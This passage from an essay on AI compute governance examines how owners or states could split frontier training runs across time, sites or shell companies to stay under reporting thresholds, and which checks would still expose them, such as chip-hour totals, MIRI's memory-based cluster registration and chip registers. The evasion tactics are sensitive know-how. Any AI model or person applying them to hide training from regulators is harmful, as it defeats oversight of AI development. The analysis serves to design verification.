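Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, so the undivided 29,000-chip run could have run on a cluster that nobody had to report.

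Little of this has taken effect. The executive order lasted until January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025, lists the customer rule as proposed but not enacted. In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was too slow to deal with structuring. The thresholds now in force in the EU and California still rely on developers to count their own compute.

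Cloud providers could also monitor uses of compute below the threshold. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends this, partly to find training runs split to stay under it. It also describes a different tactic, in which a customer moves many small tasks to the cloud to free its own chips for training. The rented chips do no part of the training, so only a total that includes the customer's own chips would reveal it.

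### Owners who write their own records

An owner with its own data centres has no outside company to bill it or check its identity. It can record one run as eleven experiments by eleven teams, and the hardware doesn't show where one project ends and the next begins. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and compute provider have an incentive to collude when they are the same company, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections.

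Splitting is even harder to detect when a state does it. Scher and Thiergart rate workload size as a poor way to verify an agreement between governments, because there is "effectively one customer". A government could coordinate every job in the country, so checking customers' identities wouldn't help either. In their example, a state divides 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres that each draw about 6 megawatts. They think a state could easily afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive.

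One proposal for detecting runs split over time is to require each declared training run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. A job that continues a hidden run starts from trained weights, so it would fail the check. Fine-tuning also starts from trained weights, so the verifier would have to trace each fine-tuned model back to a declared run and add up the compute used for both.

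Re-running samples of the work in a facility that both sides trust could also expose parts of a run trained in parallel, because updates from other sites change the weights in ways that training on the declared data would not.

Another approach is to regulate clusters instead of jobs. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, three of which require licences or monitoring for clusters above a certain speed. The limits are 10^18 FLOP per second, 10^17 FLOP per second, and the speed of 16 H100s. A single cluster at the 10^18 limit would need more than three years for a 10^26 FLOP run, and 16 H100s would need about two centuries. These limits stop an owner from spreading a run over time on one small cluster, but the owner can still divide it among many small clusters.

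The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposed the limit of 16 H100s, found this weakness in its own draft. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft already banned small clusters from training together over a network, but that if inspectors found one such cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger training run.

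MIRI's solution is to require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Older chips have more memory relative to their speed. For example, about 50 A100s stay below the speed limit, but each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit allows only 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a hidden frontier run and requires five times as many sites.

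### What an owner can't divide away

Job size is the least reliable evidence, because the owner decides what counts as one job. Duration is almost as unreliable, because the owner can save a checkpoint and resume the run as a new job within minutes. The owner can also split the run across smaller clusters, though the overhead grows with the number of clusters.

Total chip-hours are much better evidence. In the example, splitting the run over time leaves them at 69 million, and splitting it among sites raises them to 122 million. If an owner's chips have fewer than 69 million unexplained hours over the period, the run can't have taken place on those chips at the assumed speed, however the owner divided it. For a company with a large inference business, this test still depends on how well the verifier can explain the other hours.

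Splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs either, unless the owner accepts a longer run. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. They estimate that fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, while a site with 5,000 H100s is easy to hide among ordinary buildings. A register that starts at the factory can cover the chips at all those small sites, but it may miss chips sold before it began or smuggled since.

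The parts of a split run still have a common owner, but ownership records may not show it. A verifier who relies on company names will miss a run divided among shell companies. Two allied governments could also pool their chips without either owning the whole run. The verifier therefore has to find out who can direct the chips, which is a job for financial investigators and intelligence agencies more than for sensors.

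The results of the separate parts also have to be combined. If the run is split over time, each job has to pass its checkpoint to the next. If it is split across parallel sites, they have to exchange updates, or at least combine their expert models at the end. These transfers can be small enough for a network monitor to miss, but they give inspectors something specific to look for once they suspect a site. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests asking internet providers to watch for suspicious transfers, although it warns that a competent evader might defeat this.

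Splitting a run across more sites also makes it harder to keep secret. MIRI expects a hidden network under its proposed rules to need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians to install and maintain the chips. Any technician could report it, and a random inspection of one site might turn up evidence that leads to the others. *The Closing Window* notes that governments could lower the limit for unmonitored clusters further, but this would make tracking compute more difficult and more intrusive.
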